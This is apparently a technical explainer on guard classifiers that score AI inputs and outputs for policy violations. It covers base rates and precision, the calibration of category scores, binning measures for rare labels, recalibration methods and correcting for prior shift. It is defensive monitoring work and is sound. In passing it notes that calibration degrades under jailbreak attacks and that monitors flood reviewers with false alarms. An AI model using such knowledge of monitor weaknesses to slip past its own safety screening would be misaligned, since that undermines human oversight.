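# Calibrating and combining a guard classifier's category scores when violations are rare

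## Guard classifiers, category scores and rare violations

A guard classifier is a model that reads the messages going into or coming out of an AI system and scores them for violations of a safety policy. It is separate from the assistant that writes the answers. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on one open family of guard classifiers, this separation is useful in practice because an operator can update, calibrate and monitor the safety layer without changing the assistant. Some guard classifiers check a user's request before the assistant answers, some check the answer, and some check stored logs afterwards. In each case, the operator has to use the classifier's output to decide whether to allow each message, send it to a human reviewer, or block it.

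*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard classifier that takes a user request, with or without the assistant's response, and returns 14 category scores. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 for one type of harm in the model's policy, such as biological weapons, fraud, self-harm or privacy violations. The task is multi-label, meaning that an item may belong to several categories or to none, so the scores need not add up to 1. By default, the model flags an item if any score reaches 0.5.

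Separate category scores are useful mainly because different harms need different responses after a flag, though a single score would be simpler. A message about suicide, for example, calls for a different response from a request for malware. As Ovalle and colleagues note, separate scores let a team set a different threshold and review action for each type of harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, also split some of the categories in OpenAI's moderation classifier by severity, because a call to kill the members of a group can have quite different repercussions from a claim that they are dishonest. Finer categories also reduced disagreement among the people labelling the training data.

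A classifier also recognises some categories better than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories and scores detection quality for each by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Part of that spread may come from the test data, because this measure also depends on how common each category is in the data.

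Categories overlap. In one test of the Iris model at a fixed threshold, the illegal-activities score alone caught 66.4% of the harmful requests labelled with that category, while the full set of 14 scores caught 76.4%, because neighbouring categories such as fraud caught some of the requests it missed. A high score can also correctly identify a topic when the text isn't harmful. OpenAI's developer guide warns that a refusal may trigger a flag simply because it discusses harmful content, and tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

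### The basic quantities

Let V stand for "the item violates the policy" and A (for alarm) for "the classifier flags the item".

| Quantity | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | the share of all items that violate the policy | π = P(V) |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | the share of violating items that the classifier flags | R = P(A given V) |
| False-positive rate | the share of benign items that the classifier flags | F = P(A given not V) |
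| Precision | the share of flagged items that violate the policy | P(V given A) |
| Calibration | of the items with score s, a share s violates the policy | P(V given score = s) = s, for every s |

Recall is the fraction of violations that the classifier flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged messages that are violations. People often confuse the two. Reviewers can see the flagged messages, but nobody has seen most of the violations.

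Calibration is a property of the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give the example of a spam filter in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. If the filter is calibrated, 70% of the emails it gives a 70% chance of being spam are spam. A single email can't confirm or refute this, so judging calibration takes a large and varied collection of scored items with known answers.

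Prevalence can refer to one category or to all categories together. It is a property of the traffic, not the classifier, so the prevalence in a test set can be very different from that of real traffic.

### From recall to precision

Take N messages. Of these, πN violate the policy, and the classifier flags RπN of them. The remaining (1−π)N are benign, and the classifier flags F(1−π)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and leaves Bayes' rule:

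precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F)

The denominator is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a guard classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows its results on 100,000 messages from a test set that is half violations and on 100,000 messages from live traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%.

| | Balanced test | Live traffic |
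|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 50,000 | 100 |
| True alarms (90% of these) | 45,000 | 90 |
| Benign messages | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms (1% of these) | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | about 99% | about 8% |

Both columns use the same classifier. Almost every flag is right on the balanced test, but eleven in twelve are wrong on live traffic, because live traffic has a thousand benign messages for every violation and the classifier still wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones.

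Both columns are plausible. Harmful items make up 46% of the requests in the Iris test set, while Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. The assumed false-positive rate is, if anything, low. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of benign prompts on average across public benchmarks, and the Iris model flags 11.6% of safe requests at its default threshold. However, the Iris test deliberately includes harmless requests from gray areas, so everyday traffic may well produce fewer false alarms.

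The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. On the live traffic above, the classifier judges 99.0% of messages correctly, but a classifier that never flags anything would judge 99.9% correctly.

Rewriting the formula as odds shows which lever matters:

true alarms : false alarms = π/(1−π) × R/F

In the example this comes to 1/999 × 90, or about one true alarm for every eleven false ones. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 47%. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate F has to fall to πR/(1−π), which is roughly prevalence times recall when violations are rare, or 0.09% in this example.

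### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore prevalence in such calculations. Axelsson, who credits the idea behind the approach to earlier work by Matthews, introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

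The paper's next example is a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Prevalence is therefore 20 in a million, or 2×10⁻⁵. A detector that catches every intrusion, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, has a precision of only 66%. Lowering recall to a more believable 70% reduces precision only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

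Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a detector much more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. In the stated scenario, the false-alarm rate has to be below one in 100,000 per event. Several of the published detectors that the paper reviews exceeded this limit by a factor of ten to a thousand. The abstract of the first version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), presents the conclusion as contrary to what people in the field had thought.

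It would be a mistake to copy the figure of one in 100,000 into the specification of a guard classifier, because it depends on an assumed volume of logs, an assumed number of attacks, and a guess that a security officer stops believing a system when about half of its alarms are false. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to support that guess and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same one-in-two standard allows a false-positive rate about ninety times higher. The proportional relationship also applies to guard classifiers, so when violations become ten times rarer, the tolerable false-positive rate becomes ten times smaller. Operators can choose a standard other than one in two. An operator who sends flags to reviewers might accept one true alarm in ten for a grave category, but one who blocks messages outright probably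 could not.

Language model researchers have since cited the base-rate fallacy by name. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring models, gives it as the reason for reporting precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%.

### Ranking, calibration and threshold

When a guard classifier performs poorly on live traffic, the cause may be its ranking of items, the calibration of its scores, or the operator's choice of threshold. Each problem needs a different fix, so misdiagnosing it wastes effort.

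Ranking, which statisticians call discrimination, is the ability to give violating items higher scores than benign ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn violating item scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still have low precision when violations are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 0.076 when 2% of cases are attacks.

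Good ranking and good calibration can each exist without the other. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on 30 tasks with tabular data, including a dummy that gave every item the same score, the base rate. The dummy was the best calibrated of all and the worst at ranking, because its scores were correct on average but did not distinguish one item from another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case. Dividing every probability from a good cancer model by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a patient at extremely high risk would then seem to need no major surgery.

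Rescaling scores with a strictly increasing function h, which always turns a larger score into a larger score, doesn't change the AUROC. If a violating item scores s₁ and a benign item scores s₀, then s₁ > s₀ exactly when h(s₁) > h(s₀), so every comparison between a violating and a benign item comes out as before. Rescaling also adds no new combination of recall and false-positive rate, because flagging everything with an old score of at least t selects the same items as flagging everything with a new score of at least h(t).

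Suppose items scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are violations 4%, 25% and 81% of the time. The scores are too high, and squaring them to get 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81 makes them calibrated without changing the order of the items. But an operator who keeps the threshold at 0.5 will stop flagging the middle group, and may blame the recalibration when the mistake was not adjusting the threshold.

The result requires a strictly increasing map. Manokhin states it for any map that never decreases, which is too broad, because a map that sends every score to 0.3 never decreases but destroys the ranking. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting proxy measurements, correctly notes that a map with flat stretches turns different scores into ties, which can change the AUROC. Some common calibration methods produce flat stretches. With or without them, rescaling cannot add information that the scores lack. If the ranking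 is poor, the remedy is retraining, new inputs or another model.

Iris's test results show that a model can have a good F1 (a single figure combining precision and recall) and still rank items poorly. At default settings, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matches Iris on requests, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. When each model may flag at most 10% of safe requests, DeepSeek catches 87.3% of the harmful ones and Iris catches 88.6%. At a 5% limit, DeepSeek catches only 46.6%, while Iris catches 78.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute this to the scores of reasoning models, which cluster near 0 and 1. Among the items near 1, the scores of violations and false alarms are too close for a stricter threshold to separate them. When violations are rare, an operator has to set the threshold within this cluster of high scores.

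A threshold can be wrong even when ranking and calibration are both excellent. On a calibrated score, a cutoff of 0.5 means acting only when a violation is at least as likely as not, which is far too high for a category where a 5% chance already justifies a look. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a threshold should be based on the consequences of false positives and false negatives, rather than chosen to maximise some statistic. The AUROC doesn't help with choosing one. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that measures of this kind leave out the choice of threshold, so using them implicitly assumes that the threshold is already optimal.

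All of this holds for one score at a time. With several categories, rescaling a single score can change the ranking of whole messages. Say one message scores 0.6 for fraud and another 0.5 for self-harm, with nothing else of note in either. Judged by its highest score, the fraud message comes first. If calibration shows that fraud scores are twice as high as they should be, 0.6 becomes 0.3 and the order flips. Calibration therefore has to come before combination, and the rest of the work falls into line around it:

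1. Establish how the classifier produces each category score, and how closely the scores match observed frequencies.
2. Correct the scores for the difference between prevalence in training and prevalence in live traffic, which requires an estimate of the latter.
3. Combine the corrected category scores into one score or verdict.
4. Set thresholds according to the cost of each error and the reviewers' capacity, and attach an action to each. If a cheap first screen passes only some messages on to a costlier check, set the thresholds for both stages together.
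5. Test the complete system at realistic violation rates, and go back to the first step when the traffic, the attacks or the model changes.

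## How category scores are produced and how well calibrated they are

A fraud score of 0.8 can mean different things in two guard classifiers, depending on how each model computes its scores, which examples it was trained on, and whether anyone has checked the scores against correctly labeled messages.

### One output per category

The most direct design gives the model a separate output for each harm category. For each one, the network computes a logit z, a number that can be anywhere from very negative to very positive, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

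score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. Each category has its own logit, so a higher fraud score does not lower the self-harm score, as a multi-label task requires.

Ovalle and colleagues built Iris Content Guard from the first 18 layers of their own language model. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small classification layers, one for requests and one for responses. Each classification layer computes 14 scores in one pass from the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the message. The model learned its policy in training, so it needs no policy text in its input, and it generates no text when it scores a message.

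### The probability of a verdict word

Many other guard classifiers are language models that are given a policy and a message and reply "safe" or "unsafe", or "Yes" or "No". The model also computes a probability for every token it could have written, and an operator who can see those probabilities can turn them into a score. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard method, which takes only the logits of the two verdict tokens and converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1.

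score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

This equals the sigmoid of z_unsafe − z_safe, so the arithmetic is the same as before, except that the difference between two logits replaces the single logit.

*ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of guard classifiers, adds two constants to the recipe:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) is the logarithm of the probability that the model's answer begins with "Yes". A temperature T above 1 makes scores less extreme. The constant α pulls scores towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either word. Suppose the model would most likely write something else, so the probabilities are only 0.01 for "Yes" and 0.001 for "No". With T = 1, the score is 0.91 if α = 0 and 0.52 if α = 0.1. Google's published test results use T = 1 and α = 0, which is the same as the plain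 recipe.

ShieldGemma checks one policy per query, so checking six harm types takes six queries, each producing a separate category score. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies the same formula to images and recommends caching the part of the input that the queries share, to save computation.

Most generative guards do something else. As Liu and colleagues describe, they first write "safe" or "unsafe", and only after "unsafe" do they name a category. Any probability attached to the category name is therefore conditional on the verdict. To get a number comparable with Iris's fraud score, an operator has to multiply:

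P(unsafe and fraud) = P(unsafe) × P(fraud given unsafe)

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 2% and then "fraud" a probability of 90%, the fraud score should be their product, 0.018. An operator who uses 0.9 as the score will flag a message that the model rates 98% likely to be safe. The categories also share the probability for a single next word, so a message that is plainly both fraud and a privacy violation may get about 0.5 for each.

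Even the overall score depends on which labels it includes. The guard model Qwen3Guard labels text "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe". Ovalle and colleagues computed a strict score, which adds the probabilities of the last two labels, and a loose score, which uses only the probability of "Unsafe". With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the strict score caught 43.2% of harmful requests and the loose score caught 47.1%.

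A less common design estimates how likely the message is under each label. LLaDA-Guard, introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), hides parts of the message and measures how well the model can reconstruct them, once assuming the message is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. A sigmoid converts the difference between the two log-likelihoods into the score. This step assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, so the score needs a correction for prevalence before anyone reads it as a probability on live traffic.

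### Reasoning models and scores near 0 and 1

Some models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning has probably already determined the answer, so the verdict word gets a probability near 0 or 1 even for a debatable message. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. Averaging scores over several rounds of reasoning would not have helped much, because resampling the reasoning five times changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text.

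In the Iris tests, this clustering hurt the reasoning models even more on responses than on requests. When at most 5% of safe responses could be flagged, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses. The next best model, Shieldstral-1.0-3B, which writes only a one-token verdict, caught 65.7%. The reasoning model GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-highest F1 on responses at default settings but caught only 48.3% at the 5% limit, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 31.0%.

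Part of this gap arises because DeepSeek's ordinary verdicts flag 12.8% of safe responses, so meeting the limit means discarding flags from within the cluster of scores near 1. The test set also follows Iris's policy, which probably favours Iris, although most of the other models received that policy in their prompts. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the gap, because its effect varies between models. Qwen3.8-27B caught more harmful responses at low reasoning effort than at its highest setting (57.2% against 39.5%), while GLM caught fewer (39.6% against 48.3%).

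### A number the model writes

An operator can also ask a model to state its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. For some commercial models this is the only option, because the provider hides the token probabilities. The stated confidence usually refers to the model's verdict, whether that is "flag" or "do not flag", so the operator has to convert 9 out of 10 for "do not flag" to a violation score of about 0.1 before comparing it with other scores.

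*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared written and token-based confidence for six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. For all six models, the written numbers were closer to actual accuracy, but the token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Token probabilities are therefore the better scores to recalibrate where they are available, since recalibration cannot fix poor ranking.

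Written scores may not keep their calibration advantage on other tasks. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested confidence in a model's answers, not in safety verdicts, and found that written scores overstated accuracy at most of the values the model produced.

### How training data shapes a score

A classifier's score reflects how often a label applied to similar training examples, so it depends on the make-up of the training data. The two choices that matter most are which examples count as negatives for a category and how common violations are in the data.

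Iris learned from two sets of data. The first contained 60,361 records that a jury of language models had labelled as safe or harmful, naming the categories each harmful record violated. The jury's labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The second contained 106,978 unlabelled records. For these, Iris learned to reproduce soft targets, which are probabilities assigned by a larger "teacher" model and averaged over three training runs.

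The categories that the jury did not name are the hard part. If a record is labelled as fraud, is it a negative example of illegal activities? Treating it as one would penalise the model for noticing that the two often go together. It would also swamp the rare categories with negatives. Ovalle and colleagues handled this with three rules:

- A safe record is a negative example for all 14 categories.
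- A harmful record is a negative example for at most one category, which has to be unrelated to the ones it violates. They call this a "far zero". No category gets more far zeros than it has positive examples.
- Training ignores, or masks, every other unlabelled category on a harmful record.

As a result, the labelled records train the fraud output to separate fraud from safe messages and from remote harms, but rarely from neighbouring harms. A high fraud score is therefore better evidence that a message is harmful in a fraud-like way than that fraud is the correct category. The category is still usually correct. At the threshold for the 5% limit, the score for the labelled category alone caught 75.3% of harmful requests, against 78.6% for all 14 scores together. The gap was widest for sexual content, at 74.0% against 86.5%. This comparison doesn't measure how often the outputs for neighbouring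 categories also fired.

The cap on far zeros keeps rare categories from drifting towards low scores. This helps detection, but it also means the operator has no reason to expect the scores to match how often violations occur in live traffic.

ShieldGemma's training mix also differs from ordinary traffic. Its developers started with mostly synthetic examples and selected which ones human raters would label, largely by how close an earlier model's score was to 0.5. A model learns more per label from borderline cases. But about 41% of the test portion of that selection are violations, and it contains little ordinary small talk by design.

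Developers also change the mix deliberately, by counting each violation several times in training so that the model does not neglect a rare class. The effect on scores is easy to work out. If a fraction p of similar items are violations and training counts each violation w times, the score that minimises the standard training loss (cross-entropy) is

score = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 1% and w = 10, a model that has learned its task correctly outputs 9.2% rather than the 1% frequency of violations.

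Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Correlation Learning and Regularization for Multi-Label Confidence Calibration*, a paper on image recognition, attribute much of the overconfidence in neural networks to training labels of exactly 0 and 1. The usual remedy, label smoothing, replaces 1 with something like 0.9 and spreads the remainder evenly over the other categories. Chen and colleagues instead give larger shares to categories that resemble the true one, such as "potted plant" when the picture shows a vase. The multi-label form of ordinary smoothing that they give leaves every target at zero for an item with no positive label, so it would not change the targets for benign messages, which make up the vast majority of live traffic.

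### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the items into bins by score. In each bin, compare the average score with the share of items that really are violations. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |share of violations in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 80 of 100 messages score 0.1 and 8 of them are violations, while the other 20 score 0.9 and 12 of them are violations. The first bin's score matches its violation rate, and the second bin's score is 0.3 too high, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, often written as 6%.

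Studies of guard classifiers usually compute a variant that compares the model's confidence in its verdict with the verdict's accuracy. A score of 0.03 then counts as 97% confidence in "safe". Confident misses and confident false alarms fall into the same bins, so a low overall error can hide many misses. In Hu's results, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. When Hu computed the error separately for harmful and benign items, OLMo had 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones, while Llama-3.1-8B had 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. This split shows the direction of a model's mistakes, but it is a poor test of calibration on live traffic. Even perfectly calibrated scores would show a large error among violations there, because many violations rightly get low scores.

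### Why the measure fails for rare labels

A classifier that gives every message a self-harm score of 0.0004, the prevalence Markov and colleagues found, has an ECE of almost zero even though, like the dummy in Manokhin's comparison, it detects no violations.

The ECE can also be low when a classifier that does work has serious calibration errors. Suppose a million messages include 400 violations. The classifier gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.9, and 300 of those are violations. It gives the other 999,000 a score of 0.0001, which is about right, since 100 of them are violations. Anyone who reads 0.9 as a probability will be badly misled, because the actual violation rate among those messages is 0.3. But they make up only a thousandth of the total, so the ECE is about 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006.

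Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, trace the problem to how the scores are binned. Fixed-width bins leave the upper bins nearly empty, so their error estimates are mostly noise. Adaptive binning, the common alternative, puts the same number of items in each bin. For a rare label, nearly every bin then holds only scores close to zero, and one very wide bin holds the rest. In the example above, ten bins of equal count would put the 1,000 high scores in a bin with 99,000 low ones, and the result would again be 0.0006.

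Their own scheme treats each label separately and works as follows:

1. Split the items into positive predictions, with scores of 0.5 or more, and negative predictions.
2. Divide each group into bins of equal size, five for each group by default. Use fewer bins if some would hold fewer than five items.
3. Average the gaps over the bins without weighting them by size.
4. Average the result over all labels.

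In the example, the five upper bins are each off by about 0.6 and the five lower bins by almost nothing, so the error is about 0.30. Someone about to act on the high scores could reasonably take this as a warning that those scores are poorly calibrated.

Henning and colleagues tested the scheme on two large text collections, news articles with 103 topics and hospital notes with 8,930 medical codes. On the news articles, 73% of the non-empty fixed-width bins held ten items or fewer, against 22% under the new scheme. On the hospital notes, the figures were 40% and 2%. Adaptive binning made more common labels look worse calibrated, although models usually learn common labels better. The ranking of the models stayed the same under nine combinations of bin number and minimum bin size.

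They also measured what the usual remedies for rare classes do to calibration. These are the results for BERT, a small language model, on the news data:

| Training method | Macro F1 | Calibration error, all topics | Calibration error, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Same extra weight on all positives | 68.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Extra weight based on topic frequency | 67.2 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
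| Repeating examples of rare topics | 68.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

Macro F1 is F1 averaged over topics. All figures are in percentage points. Extra weight and repetition made calibration worse, as the formula for w predicts. Focal loss, which gives less weight to items the model already classifies correctly and confidently, improved both detection and calibration.

The new scheme still gives a near-perfect result to the constant score of 0.0004. If a classifier never predicts a label, all the bins contain negative predictions, and each one matches the base rate. Henning and colleagues saw this in the medical data, where codes that the model never predicted had errors close to zero. The calibration error is therefore of little use without a measure of ranking. Small bins are another weakness, since the share of violations among five items can only change in steps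 of 20 percentage points. The split at 0.5 also suits a guard classifier badly if the operator acts at 0.05. Henning and colleagues allow a split at the operator's own threshold, as long as anyone comparing models uses the same threshold for all of them.

### One label at a time or the whole vector

So far, calibration has been per label. A stricter version applies to the whole label vector, the list of yes-or-no answers for all categories. A prediction is correct only if every answer is right, and its confidence should match how often that happens. That confidence is usually estimated by multiplying the confidences for the separate labels. With 14 categories and 95% confidence in each, the product is 49%. With thousands of labels, it is too close to zero to check in practice. Multiplying also assumes that mistakes on different labels are independent, which is doubtful when categories overlap,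 as fraud and illegal activities do.

Other researchers have pooled the decisions for all labels into one set of bins. Henning and colleagues warn that this lets errors cancel out. Suppose half of the decisions scored 0.6 concern fraud, where 30% are violations, and the other half concern self-harm, where 90% are. Together 60% are violations, so the scores look perfectly calibrated, although both categories are off by 30 percentage points. Operators who set a threshold for each category need the scores to be calibrated separately for each one. This calibration alone does not give them the probability that a message violates at least one category, which also depends on how the categories overlap.

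### How well calibrated guard classifiers are

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guard models' calibration, using nine models and 12 public datasets. They measured only the overall safe-or-unsafe verdict, because the models' categories differ too much to compare. The models' average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% on responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, well above their accuracy. Calibration error on prompts rose further under jailbreak attacks.

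The averages combine very different errors on individual datasets. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Part of the difference comes from the make-up of the test sets. SimpleSafetyTests contains only unsafe prompts, so any model that leans strongly towards "unsafe" will look well calibrated on it. The share of unsafe items ranges from about 13% to 100% across the datasets, and even 13% is far higher than is likely in ordinary traffic.

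The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Lek and colleagues have since tested newer guards on seven public datasets, and found little sign of progress:

| Guard | ECE | Log loss | Ranking (area under the precision-recall curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 | 87.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 | 92.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 | 90.6 |
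| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.40 | 87.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 | 90.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 94.1 |

Qwen3Guard, from 2025, ranks items best but has the highest calibration error in the table. Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, is less well calibrated than its predecessor, and its log loss is much higher than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE and log loss, but its own developers ran that test.

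Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report an error of 33.8% for WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. On the same items, Hu found an average ECE of 0.13 for four dedicated guards and 0.205 for general-purpose models, so specialised training seems to help. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports the lowest figure for a recent guard, 4.3% for ResponseGuard, which outputs a score without writing any reasoning.

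### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the model alone and passes its scores through a corrective function. The standard methods differ in how flexible this function is and in what data they need:

| Method | Corrected score | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(z / T) | logits, and labelled items to fit one number |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(a·z + b) | logits, and labelled items to fit two numbers |
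| Isotonic regression | the best-fitting step function that never decreases | scores, and many labelled items |
| Contextual calibration | each class's probability divided by its probability for a blank input, then rescaled | token probabilities and the guard's prompt, but no labels |

**Temperature scaling** works well when a model's scores are too extreme in both directions. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, which cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. ResponseGuard's error fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. The labelled items have to resemble the traffic, though. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, and applied them to the other datasets. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Fitting on just 100 examples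 from the right source worked better. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the XSTest temperature reduced the original Llama Guard's error from 28.6% to 26.0%, while the temperature from matching data reduced it to 19.9%.

Temperature scaling works poorly for rare violations because it can't move a score across 0.5. If messages scored 0.6 are violations 5% of the time, no temperature will correct the score. A temperature above 1 also raises every score below 0.5. At T = 2, a benign message's score rises from 0.001 to 0.031. At T = 9, the value Hu's procedure produced for Llama-3.1-8B on balanced data, it rises to 0.32. A temperature fitted on balanced data can therefore reduce the measured error on that data while making scores on live traffic far too high.

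**Platt scaling** adds the constant b, which shifts all the logits by the same amount and so can lower every score at once. In the study of gated automation, it reduced the ECE of an underconfident score from 0.22 to 0.006, so it can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence. It fits a straight line from the old logits to the correct ones, so it will leave errors where the true relationship is curved.

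**Isotonic regression** assumes nothing about the shape of the calibration curve except that risk never falls as the score rises. For example, if six items in order of increasing score are benign, benign, violation, benign, violation and violation, the third and fourth are in the wrong order. The method averages their labels, giving corrected scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Its weaknesses are that it turns different scores into ties and can assign a probability of 1 from very few items, in this case two. When violations are rare, the steps that matter most are fitted to the fewest examples.

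**Contextual calibration** tries to correct a guard's scores without labels. It feeds the guard a blank input, treats any preference for one verdict as bias, and divides that bias out. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it helped most guards a little on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%, and MD-Judge's error on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. WildGuard's error probably rose because the guard sensibly gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe. The method therefore divides every "unsafe" probability by 0.005, and a message with a 5% chance of being unsafe ends up with about 91% after rescaling. Consistent with this, WildGuard's error fell to almost nothing on test sets with only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

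A related method, batch calibration, divides each message's class probabilities by their averages over a batch of unlabelled messages. In effect, it assumes a typical message should come out near 50%. If the average "unsafe" probability in live traffic is 1%, a message with exactly that probability moves to 50%, so the method is unsuitable where violations are rare.

Methods that use labels need labeled examples of every category, and examples of rare categories are hard to find. At a prevalence of 0.04%, an operator would have to label about 250,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 cases of self-harm. Henning and colleagues mention earlier work by Kranzlein and colleagues that fits one correction for a group of classes with similar frequency. This gives each correction more labels to use but assumes that the classes' scores are wrong in similar ways. A correction can also stop working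 when the input format changes. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard meant to work across several interfaces. Without special training for calibration, the guard's confidence shifted between interfaces, and a threshold tuned on development data would have sent most cases to review.

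## Correcting scores when violations are rarer than in training

Part of the error in a guard's scores arises because violations are rarer in live traffic than in training, and an operator can calculate the size of that part. If half of the training examples were violations but only 0.1% of live messages are, the scores are too high for that reason alone. The calculation uses the share of violations in training and in live traffic, and needs no labels beyond those used to estimate the two shares.

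### The formula

Suppose that a classifier's score s for a message x is a correct probability under the training mix. Bayes' rule splits the odds of a violation (its probability divided by the probability of no violation) into two factors:

s/(1−s) = π_train/(1−π_train) × L(x)

Here π_train is the share of violations in training, and L(x) is how many times as often messages like x occur among violations as among benign messages. Under prior shift, violations become rarer, but the violations look the same as before and so do the benign messages. L(x) therefore keeps its value, and the correct live probability p satisfies

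p/(1−p) = π_live/(1−π_live) × L(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L(x), which nobody could have measured anyway:

live odds = training odds × (live prior odds / training prior odds)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the multiplication becomes an addition:

logit(p) = logit(s) + c, where c = logit(π_live) − logit(π_train)

If 50% of training examples are violations, the training prior odds are 1. If 0.1% of live traffic is violations, the live prior odds are 1/999, and c is −6.9. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99. Dividing by 999 gives corrected odds of about 0.1, or a probability of about 0.09. A score of 0.999 has odds of 999, so its corrected odds are 1, or a probability of 0.5.

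| Score on a balanced mix | Live prevalence 1% | Live prevalence 0.1% | Live prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

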